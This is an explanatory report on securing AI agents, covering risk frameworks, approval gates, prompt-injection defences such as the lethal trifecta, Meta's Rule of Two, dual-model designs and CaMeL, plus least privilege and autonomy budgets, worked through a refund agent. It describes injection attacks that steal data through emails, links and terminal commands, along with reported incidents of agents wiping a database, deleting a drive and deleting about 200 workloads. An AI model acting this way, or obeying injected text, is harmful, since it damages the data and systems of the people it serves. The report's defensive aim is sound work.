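The framework links 46 risks to recommended controls. Every team must adopt the fundamental controls and may adapt the standard ones, and the rest are best practice for high-risk systems. An organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and deals with the risks that reach a minimum score on both. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool that finds the relevant risks once a team has declared an agent's capabilities.

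In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a hypothetical research agent. Ten of them reach the minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and the team has to adopt or adapt 17 controls. These minimums would exclude a catastrophic failure with an impact of 5 and a middling likelihood of 3. A company could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5. The framework is also unclear about human approval, which it classes as fundamental for "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" but as standard in a separate entry on high-impact actions. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has had no empirical evaluation.

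Eight powers deserve particular attention.

Running code comes first because it can give an agent many other powers. Khoo and colleagues require teams to run an agent's code in an isolated environment, with the network off by default, and to scan the code for security flaws. They also require a review of all agent-written code before it runs, which would be hard to sustain for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour. It would be more practical to let the agent work freely inside the isolated environment and have a person approve anything that leaves it.

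Open web access exposes the agent to prompt injection from malicious sites. Khoo and colleagues rate this risk 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood in their research example, because real attacks have succeeded and attackers need no access to the company's systems. Their controls include using a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages, and filtering for injected instructions. If the agent still reads harmful content, a human reviewer can block the resulting action at an approval gate.

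When an agent operates a computer through its screen, its side effects are hard to list. The same click can open a menu or place an order, so the system has to determine what each click will do to know whether it needs approval. Khoo and colleagues require that a person can interrupt the agent immediately and take over whenever sensitive data must be entered. They also recommend limiting the agent to trusted sites and programs.

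For payments, they recommend that the agent only propose each transaction, the user confirm it and separate software carry it out. If there are signs of fraud, high-risk systems should get confirmation through another channel, such as a phone call. A person can also approve a set of payments in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, has a payroll agent that the human resources director authorises before each monthly run. The authorisation covers which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer.

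GovTech Singapore cites reports that Replit's AI coding assistant wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. In another reported case, an agent in Antigravity deleted a developer's entire D: drive while clearing temporary files. Khoo and colleagues treat recoverable storage as fundamental and human approval of destructive changes as standard. Putting recoverable storage first makes sense because a backup still helps if someone approves the wrong deletion.

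Access to credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and the ability to change permissions can undermine the approval tiers. If an agent can raise its own permissions, it can remove the approval gates. GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks* lists this among the dangers of letting agents manage computer systems. An agent's keys should give it only the access it needs, and IMDA advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. An agent should never be able to change its own permissions, even with approval, because one careless approval could disable all later approval gates.

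Sub-agents can weaken approval gates indirectly. An agent might hand a restricted task to a sub-agent with broader permissions, and an approver might see only the original request. IMDA recommends that authority generally be non-transferable, but notes that current identity systems work poorly when agents create other agents. Attaching the gate to the tool helps, because the payment tool can then require approval whichever agent calls it. The company should also cap the number of sub-agents.

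The ARC Framework has no separate entry for offensive cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, though Khoo and colleagues mention tests for them, such as CVE-Bench. These skills lie mostly in the model, so a reviewer who looks only at tools could miss them. An agent with a strong model, a terminal and a network connection might be able to attack other systems without being given a hacking tool. For an agent whose job is security testing, the reviewer could require a fixed list of targets, consent from the targets' owners and approval before the agent exploits any weakness it finds.

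### High-risk uses in law

The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems by their purpose, so a project needs a legal check as well as a review of its capabilities. An agent that only read job applications and ranked candidates would have almost no side effects, but hiring is a high-risk use under the Act. A coding agent that could delete a company's database might not be classified as high-risk.

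An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed the start dates for the EU's rules on high-risk AI, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, from the trade association European Outdoor Group, notes that the December 2027 date applies to employment systems. Older guidance that gives August 2026 for hiring systems is out of date.

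Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* specifies that the delay covers the requirements and obligations in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Other parts of the law have their own dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (July 2026) lists guidelines on classifying high-risk systems among the documents the European Commission still had to issue. When negotiators agreed on the changes in May, they kept a duty for providers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category, so a company cannot decide in private that the rules do not apply.

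Adding human approval does not by itself take a hiring agent out of the Act's high-risk category, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps recruiters in charge of shortlisting and final selection and shows them why its agents ranked candidates as they did. These safeguards are sensible, but an employer in the EU would still need to check its legal duties. The Act does not list handling a retailer's refunds as a high-risk use.

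### The refund agent with approval gates

A reviewer who took this approach would approve the refund agent on conditions. The agent could pay refunds of up to $50 automatically, but a staff member would have to approve anything larger, and the agent could not change payment details.

| Action | What a mistake could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email or look up an order | Bring personal data into the agent's context, from which it could reach a reply | Agent |
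| Refund up to $50 | Lose up to $50, which the retailer may never recover | Agent |
| Refund more than $50 | Lose up to $500 on the largest requests so far | Agent proposes, staff approve |
| Send a standard reply | Misinform a customer until the retailer sends a correction | Agent |
| Send a reply in its own words | Reveal someone's data or make a promise the retailer must honour | Agent drafts, staff approve |
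| Change the card or account that receives a refund | Send money to a thief | Staff only |

A refusal can deprive a customer of money the retailer owes, so the standard refusal should explain how to reach a person. A team could easily leave refusals off the list because they move no money.

The average refund of $40 does not show how many requests exceed $50, so the support team would have to count them. Suppose 80% of the 1,000 daily requests are for $50 or less and average $20, while the other 20% average $120. Staff would then review 200 requests a day, worth $24,000 of the daily $40,000. At two minutes each, that would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, roughly one full-time job. The agent would pay the other $16,000 without review. If it wrongly granted 2% of the smaller requests, the retailer would lose $320 a day, compared with $800 if the agent decided every request at the same error rate.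 Errors that staff missed on larger refunds would add to the $320.

The limit would also reduce the damage from an email that fooled the model. If all 1,000 requests used the same wording, the automatic refunds would cost at most $50,000, compared with $500,000 without gates. This holds only if the refund tool enforces the limit in code. The tool must also add up all refunds on an order, or a customer could claim $200 in four parts. A second limit, on each customer's total, would cover claims spread over several small orders. The $50 limit on each refund does not cap the daily total, so an attacker could take more money by sending more emails.

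Changes to payment details get stricter treatment because a reviewer can't easily tell whether a new account number belongs to the customer or to a thief, which makes approval a weak check. Refunds should go back to the original payment method, and staff should handle exceptions, such as a closed bank account, after checking the customer's identity. The agent would have no tool for changing payment details, so no email could cause it to change them.

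Unlike the fixed workflow, this agent could handle a message about two orders or work out what a confused customer wanted. That flexibility would take up staff time, because unusual messages are the most likely to need a reply in the agent's own words, and each of those replies would wait for approval. If several hundred such messages arrived each day, reading the drafts could take longer than approving the refunds.

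## The case for limits that hold even if the model is deceived

An approval gate protects a company only if the approver notices that something is wrong. Security specialists assume that some text will eventually deceive the model, and they ask what the rest of the system would then allow. For each tool, the reviewer imagines that an attacker is choosing the calls. If the company could tolerate the worst call the software would carry out, the project can go ahead even if the model is easily deceived.

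The assumption is needed because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. Developers can tell a model to ignore instructions in emails, and companies sell filters that look for injected text, but neither always works. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that sellers often claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter had a 95% chance of catching each malicious email, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). An attacker who learned from each failure would probably need fewer emails.

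In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base a design rule on the assumption: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can meet this standard, so they recommend agents that can do less but resist attack.

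### Where to draw the boundaries

The reviewer first draws the system and marks each line that data or requests cross:

| What crosses the line | What could go wrong | What code can check |
|---|---|---|
| A user's request to the model | The user has no right to the action, or has pasted in text from an attacker's website | The user's own permissions |
| A tool's result to the model | A web page or email contains instructions | Whether the result fits a narrow format, such as a date |
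| A saved note from memory to the model | An instruction planted in one session returns in a later one | Where the note came from |
| Another agent's message to the model | An attacker controls the other agent | The sender's identity and which tasks it may hand over |
| The model's tool call to the harness | A deceived model requests a harmful action | Permissions and inputs, at every call |
| A message or web request to an outside system | Private data leaves with it | Whether the recipient is on an approved list |

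The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They also advise organisations to vet the tools as well as the results, partly because models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

How far to trust the user depends on the project. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the user of a personal email assistant, who already has all the assistant's access, and look for attackers among the people who send emails to that user. The user of a public booking assistant may be the attacker. In one of their examples, a customer books a table for six and then asks for a list of all the allergies that earlier customers reported, presenting the request as a dietary preference.

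With the lines drawn, the reviewer can do the taint tracing that IMDA recommends. This means marking the data from each untrusted source as tainted, applying the same mark to anything derived from it, and looking for tainted inputs to consequential tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example:

1. A tool reads the messages in a chat channel.
2. A model finds Bob's email address in them.
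3. Another tool sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Anyone who can post in the channel could post a false address for Bob, so both the messages and the address are tainted. The invitation's text is not tainted, because it was in the plan before the agent read the channel. If the sending tool rejects tainted recipients, a false address does no harm.

A reviewer can trace a design like this on paper before anyone writes code. This can also reveal untrusted text in places that look safe. For example, a retailer owns its order database, but customers wrote the delivery notes and gift messages in it.

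### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An email assistant has all three, so an attacker can email it to say that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted from the inbox. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

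External communication covers more than sending messages. When an agent loads an image from a website, it sends that site a web address, and the address can contain stolen data. A link the agent shows its user can send data the same way if the user clicks it.

Outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to cut off, as Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog. OpenAI did this in part in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong in this mode, but it has fewer ways to send data out.

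Small gaps in such a limit matter. Anthropic's Claude could open web addresses that its user had typed or a search had returned, and any link on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opened.

### The Rule of Two

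An agent that knows no secrets can still delete files or place orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover this kind of harm. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three and cannot start a new session with an empty context, it should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Meta intends the rule to apply until research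 makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

An email assistant could follow the rule in three ways, each with a drawback:

| Property removed | How | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read emails only from trusted senders, such as close friends | An attacker may have taken over a friend's account |
| B | Work in a test environment without real data | The assistant cannot handle its owner's real inbox |
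| C | Write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft | A trusted recipient may act on a false message |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain the last drawback. If an assistant can email only people in its own organisation, an attacker cannot use it to send data out but can still use it to ask someone there to ignore a security alert.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in its context.

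Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to the label, because untrusted input and the power to change state can together do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system. An agent without B could therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

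Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads comments from the public and updates a shop's opening hours on its website. The agent sees no private data, so a reviewer might tick only A and C. But a comment could persuade the agent to announce that the shop had closed for good, which makes the website a sensitive system. To judge B properly, a reviewer has to work out what a bad change could do, which requires a list of side effects like the one used to set approval gates.

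The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because an agent with all three properties still complies if a person approves its actions. Meta concedes that a user might confirm a warning blindly. The rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes either.

Some developers think models will soon resist injection well enough to make such rules unnecessary. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that no attack on its coding agent had succeeded in a test it commissioned. But Willison wants more independent confirmation and would still deny agents access to dangerous tools and data.

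### One model to read and another to plan

A system can also keep the three properties apart by dividing the work between two models. Willison proposed this design, the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes material between them.

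Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how such a system could email an address that appears in an untrusted document:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address.
2. The orchestrator stores the answer under a name, such as $VAR.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with $VAR as the recipient. It can use the name but cannot see what the name stands for.
4. The orchestrator replaces the name with the address and runs the tool.

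If the document contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, concludes that injected text cannot add a tool call under this design and can only make an answer wrong.

A wrong answer can still do damage. The document could supply the attacker's address, and the email would go there. If the quarantined model has access to private notes as well as the attacker's text, it can also copy the notes into a reply, which the privileged model then sends without access to its contents.

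A narrow output format reduces these dangers. Suppose an agent has to collect a month's invoices from a folder. A separate quarantined model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks this model into answering yes, but a fake invoice could have done the same, and the other files are unaffected.

In a simpler design, a single model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. This gives weaker protection because injected text can still influence the details of each call. For example, an assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could be tricked into moving confidential ones to a public drive.

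### Tracking where data came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines the two-model design with automatic taint tracing. Nikolaou and colleagues, who built their own system on top of it, explain how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter that runs the program calls the tools and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model. The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. At each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

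One policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source, such as the user. If an email supplies the password, the interpreter blocks the change, even if the email has fooled the quarantined model. Nikolaou and colleagues write a similar rule that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount is tainted.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. If a sandbox permits email, an attacker can hide stolen data in a plausible message and send it out. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose features make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

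Tags can also miss information that leaks through the plan's choices. Suppose a plan asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and sends one of two fixed messages depending on the answer. An attacker's text could make the model answer yes only when a private note contains a certain fact. Neither message includes anything from the note, so the tags don't block either one, but a recipient who knows the scheme can tell from the message whether the note contains that fact. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds this weakness in tags that track data but not the plan's branches. A single run reveals only one yes or no, but an attacker could learn more by repeating the attack.

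CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express rules about the order of steps, such as a security team's rule that an agent must request approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. In a test on seven plans that each broke one rule, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The difference was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express. The method would still be useful alongside approval gates, because code could reject any plan that left out a required approval.

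### What these designs cost

Rules about the origin of data also block legitimate requests. If a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the payment rule blocks the transfer even if the invoice is genuine, because the account number and the amount come from the email. The company could let the assistant take the account number from its own register of suppliers and the amount from a purchase order, but someone has to keep those records up to date.

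Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, with no attacks present. CaMeL completed 49 tasks as intended. In 22 tasks, neither system's plan did what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably do better on those. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a security rule. They blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks and none of the 20 travel tasks. The experiment did not test the same model without protection, so it doesn't show how many tasks an ordinary agent would have completed.

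These limits reduce an agent's usefulness most when its next step depends on what it has just read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what the assistant does next. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more if it cannot read its query results, because it cannot check whether they answer the question or whether another query is needed.

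These designs would be even more limiting for the agent that investigates a broken checkout page, because nobody could plan the investigation before reading the error log. They restrict an agent's main advantage over a fixed workflow, which is that it can change course based on what it finds.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

An attacker does not always need to deceive the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. These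 actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs, so nobody notices for some time.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the agent could approve a payment that the attacker could not approve directly. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it can write almost anywhere on the company's devices.

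The main defence is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The update agent needs to install software but not to delete logs. The agencies would limit each permission to particular resources, operations and periods. They would also replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job ends, so an attacker who stole a credential would have little time to use it. They would have the system check authorisation at every request.

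These limits have to cover every route to a resource. Willison describes an attack on Google's Antigravity in which the coding agent could not open a file of access keys with its file tools and tried a terminal command instead. He recommends that any keys a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

A company can also use delegated credentials, so the agent acts with the rights of the person who made the request. If an employee may approve purchases of up to $1,000, the payment system would refuse a $50,000 purchase that the employee requested through the agent. The system needs a reliable record of who made each request.

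Delegation does little against prompt injection, however. If an agent reads a supplier's email on the finance director's behalf, any instructions in that email can lead the agent to misuse the director's rights. For that task, the agent should have far fewer rights than the director.

The agencies also suggest dividing the work among roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries and delegated powers that expire. In the purchasing example, the Reader could extract details from suppliers' emails, the Orchestrator could match those details to purchase orders, and the Actuator could pay only accounts already in the supplier register. An attacker who took over one of the Reader's tools could submit a false invoice, but could not change a contract or add a new account.

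The agencies would have several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes goes ahead, and would add human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all use the same model and read the same email, because the same text could fool all of them.

### The refund agent with a restricted reader

The refund agent as proposed has all three of Meta's properties. It reads emails from anyone, has access to the order and payment systems, and can send money and replies. The Rule of Two would permit it only under supervision. At two minutes each, checking all 1,000 requests would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. A reviewer who took the security approach would ask the support team to divide the agent instead:

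1. A reader model with no tools turns the email into an order number and a reason code, as in the fixed workflow.
2. A planner that never sees the email receives those two values. It looks up the order, consults other records if necessary, and either requests a refund or passes the case to staff.
3. The refund tool makes the workflow's checks on ownership and earlier refunds, takes the amount from the order record and pays only to the original payment method.
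4. The system sends its reply to the address on the customer's account.

The reader has only property A, and the planner has only B and C. The refund tool's credential would allow refunds and no other payments.

If the planner is ordinary code, the design is almost the same as that workflow, although the reasons for choosing it are different. The planner could instead be a model that decides which records to consult. For a parcel that never arrived, it might check the courier's tracking data and then look for an earlier claim on the same order. If a message is about several orders, the reader could also return an order number and reason code for each, since the refund tool would check every pair.

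Taint tracing shows what still needs protection. The order number comes from the email, and the sender's address doesn't prove who owns the order, because senders can forge their addresses. For a similar chatbot at a furniture shop, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that customers give their login details before the chatbot starts a return. If a forged request still got through, the refund would go to the real buyer, so the forger would gain nothing, but the retailer would lose the money. Customers wrote some of the text in the order database, so the planner should receive only dates, amounts and status codes from it.

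Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest a way to write more personal replies safely, which is to remove the customer's message from the model's context before the model writes the answer. For a refund, the model would see only the reason code, the order's status and the decision. Injected text could not control the wording, so staff would not have to approve every draft. But the reply would miss anything the reason code left out, such as a customer's offer to accept a different colour instead of a refund.

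The retailer might still want staff to approve large refunds, because this design does not detect lies. It also does not limit how many refunds go out in a day. If a rumour spread online that the retailer never checked reports of damage, thousands of customers could claim refunds for goods that had arrived intact. Each email would give a real order number and a permitted reason, so the system would pay the refund.

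## The case for autonomy budgets that grow with evidence

The divided refund agent could still pay thousands of false claims in a day, because each claim would pass its checks. An autonomy budget would cap the total, and the retailer would raise the cap only as the agent built up a good record.

Supporters of budgets find ordinary permissions too crude because an agent either can delete files, for example, or cannot. An agent that can't will eventually need a person to delete a file for it, but one that can could delete every file within reach if it makes one mistake in choosing them. A budget of ten deletions an hour would let the agent do routine cleaning while limiting the damage from the same mistake to ten files in any hour.

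### How a cleanup agent deleted 200 workloads

Sachin Malhotra works on the Anthropic team that maintains the company's systems for automatically testing and merging code. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, he described an agent that cleaned up a shared cluster of computers. The agent listed the workloads (running programs and jobs) it had classified as unneeded and prepared to delete them. One stage of the selection produced nothing, which removed the filter, so the agent selected every workload. It deleted about 200 of them within 90 seconds.

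The mistake affected roughly 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress, so the amount of lost work is unknown. The agent acted so fast that a colleague who stopped it after a minute would have saved only about a third of the workloads.

The agent used its human operator's access key, so the operator had permission to do everything it did. A person with the same key usually works slowly enough to notice when the wrong jobs start disappearing. Malhotra points out that companies don't watch a new engineer's every keystroke. They give the engineer useful access and someone to ask for help, and they put barriers around catastrophic actions. He thinks agents need the same.

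This is one incident at one company, but it took only a faulty selection, an old kind of software bug. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security framework for agents that manage computer clusters, describes runaway actions as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. That is a judgement, since the paper reports no measurements.

### What a budget counts

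"Autonomy budget" has no standard definition. In Harn, software for running agents, it is the number of decisions an agent may make alone per hour or per day before it has to wait for a person's approval. Podala Narasimha gives each agent separate budgets for tool calls, changes within a period, spending and tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the costs of AI coding, applies the term to a combination of money, risk and human attention. It suggests choosing the plan for a task that gives the highest value of

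V − λC − μL − νH

where V is the expected value of the usable work, C is its cost, L is the expected loss from failures and H is the human attention it takes. The organisation picks the weights λ, μ and ν. Suppose all three weights are 1 and every quantity is in dollars. A task worth $100 costs $10 to run and $20 in staff time, and has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, an expected loss of $50. The result is $20, so the task is worth delegating. If the chance of damage is really 2%, the result is −$30. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely before building the agent.

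The formula helps a team decide what to delegate, but it cannot stop an agent that is already running. For that, the budget needs a unit that software can count:

| Unit | Example of a limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 rounds of the loop | One round can include a destructive command |
| Tool calls | 50 calls per task | One call can change many items |
| Tokens | 100,000 per task | A harmful command can be very short |
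| Working time | 10 minutes | The agent can delete hundreds of items in that time |
| Cost of running the agent | $5 per task | The agent can still make large payments to other people |
| Writes | 20 deletions an hour | A trivial deletion counts the same as a serious one |
| Money paid out | $2,000 an hour | The agent can leak data without paying anyone |

Limits on steps, tool calls, tokens, time and running costs prevent a huge bill. They do little to limit other damage, because an agent could delete 200 workloads with one short command. To limit that damage, the software has to count the items the agent changes or the money it pays out.

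### Refilling limits, alerts and a second key

Malhotra would put a limit on every kind of write. An agent could make a certain number of changes in each period without approval. Once it reached the limit, the system would refuse the next change and report the count. The allowance would replenish over time. An agent might get a larger allowance for workloads in its own part of the cluster than for shared ones.

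After the deletions, a neighbouring team built a check into the cluster that caps deletions per hour for each type of resource and each area. People can override it in exceptional cases, but the override does not work inside an agent's session, so an agent has to ask a person to run the command. Malhotra estimates that a limit would have stopped the cleanup agent after a few tens of workloads, which could still have included somebody's training job.

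He would also let agents act alone only where a mistake is easy to see. His team's software can skip an unreliable test, so it no longer holds up new code, and can switch it back on later. If an agent wrongly switches a test on, the test fails visibly and a person can skip it again. But a real bug may reach users when an agent wrongly skips a test, even though every check looks fine. The agent may therefore switch tests on, but only the engineer on call may skip them, so the two actions need separate permissions.

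Some problems are visible only across many actions. Another agent on Malhotra's team opened an investigation whenever a test job failed, and the team set an alert on the number of investigations per hour. The alert went off one morning when a single infrastructure fault made dozens of jobs fail with the same error. Each investigation was reasonable on its own, but together they duplicated work. The team added an instruction to look for a shared cause first, and the agent followed it the next time. Malhotra says that written instructions like this work about 80% of the time, which is good enough to reduce duplicate work but not to protect training jobs.

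Under what Malhotra calls the undo test, an agent's freedom to act depends on whether it can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the effects would be if it got the action wrong. If the agent can undo the action and the possible damage is acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it go ahead. Otherwise the action needs a second key, meaning someone else's consent, and a record of who gave it and why. For example, an agent can release a new feature to all internal testers, watch for bug reports and switch the feature off again. It can only propose a public release, which another party with a separate key has to carry out. This resembles Dayos's approval tiers, but the undo test is stricter in requiring that the agent itself be able to reverse the action.

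All these limits depend on knowing which agent is acting. If an agent could state its own name, it could use up the allowance for "Sachin", call itself "Sachin two" and start again. In Malhotra's design, every outgoing request passes through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real credentials and stamps each request with the agent's identity, which the agent cannot edit. Any job the agent starts on the cluster, and any further jobs that job starts, carry the same identity, so they all share the agent's allowance.

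### Contracts with a budget

Ye and Tan (2026) formalize the idea in *Agent Contracts*. They cite a report of a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no spending limit, and its owners received a bill for $47,000.

An agent contract has seven parts, which Ye and Tan write as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

- I and O describe the inputs the agent will receive and the outputs it must deliver.
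- S lists the tools and skills it may use.
- R sets a limit for each resource, such as tokens, web searches or dollars.
- T sets the start time and the longest permitted duration.
- Φ sets the conditions for success, and Ψ sets the conditions that end the work whether or not it has succeeded.

For each resource i, the amount used by time t, cᵢ(t), must stay within its budget bᵢ. Running out of any one resource ends the contract, even if plenty of the others remain.

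An agent can issue smaller contracts to sub-agents, but the total they use must stay within the parent's budget B. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. They suggest keeping back 10% to 15% as a reserve and dividing the rest equally, by negotiation, or in proportion to the expected difficulty of each job. In the proportional version, sub-agent j receives

bⱼ = (ωⱼ / Σω) × (B − reserve)

where ωⱼ is the estimated difficulty of its job and Σω is the sum of all the estimates. Suppose three sub-agents share 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 in reserve and difficulties of 3, 2 and 1. They receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 goes into the reserve, and the other two can draw on the combined 30,000.

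The software receives the token count for a model call only after the call ends, so a contract can block the next call but cannot stop a single call from going over the limit.

In the largest of four experiments, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. Each run with a contract was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while runs without one had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token limit probably contributed little to the saving, because token use varied so little among the runs with contracts that none of them can have come near 50,000. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and model calls, or from the prompts, which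 included the agents' remaining budget.

In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics together. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law, which the system enforced when it divided the budget. Agents could still exceed their allowances, and one with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

Limits can also make the work worse. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with no extended reasoning and an 8-second limit solved 70%, while one with moderate reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 86%. In a smaller test of writing 24 crisis messages, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens at similar quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never delivered a message. These results support using budgets to control running costs, but none of the experiments measured damage to outside systems, such as deleted workloads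 or wrong payments.

### Enforcing a budget

Cloud companies already sell tools for this. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* that developers set limits per round, per task and per day. The software should check these limits before each call and outside the agent's own loop, so that injected text cannot cause the agent to bypass them. AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches a daily limit, so that ordinary heavy use does not stop work, and cutting off a single session that runs out of control.

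AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to cap a running total. One sample rule blocks transfers once the total requested within five minutes reaches $3,000. If an agent requests three transfers of $1,000 in that time, the first two go through and the rule blocks the third.

A spending limit can fail if it counts transfers at the wrong time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a limit of $5,000 that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is zero at each check and all three go through, for $6,000. A rule that counts transfers when the agent requests them blocks the third.

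AWS also warns that these totals cover a single session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. Anyone able to start a new session can therefore restart the count, which is the same weakness as letting an agent rename itself. AWS also offers limits tied to the caller's identity, but *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that these let requests through by default if the limiting service fails. They also count requests per second or minute, according to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, so they cannot enforce an hourly limit in dollars. A company that needs one firm limit across all sessions should keep the total in the payment system and have that system refuse payments when it cannot read the total.

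Docker's *Budget* documents similar controls for agents that run on Docker's software. A developer can cap money, tokens and working time. Agents that use the same named budget share one limit, so creating more sub-agents under that budget doesn't raise it. Docker checks the limits between turns, so a run can exceed them by whatever the current turn uses. In its sample message, a run stops after using $0.0312 of a $0.03 limit. A new session starts a new budget here too, and a model with no listed price doesn't count toward the money limit.

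### $2,000 an hour for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent pay up to $2,000 in each clock hour (such as 9:00 to 10:00). Once the agent reaches that limit, requests go to staff until the next hour begins. If customers write evenly around the clock, the usual $40,000 a day comes to about $1,667 an hour, just under the limit. If they all write within the same 12 hours, the average is about $3,333 an hour, and staff would have to handle about 40% of the money.

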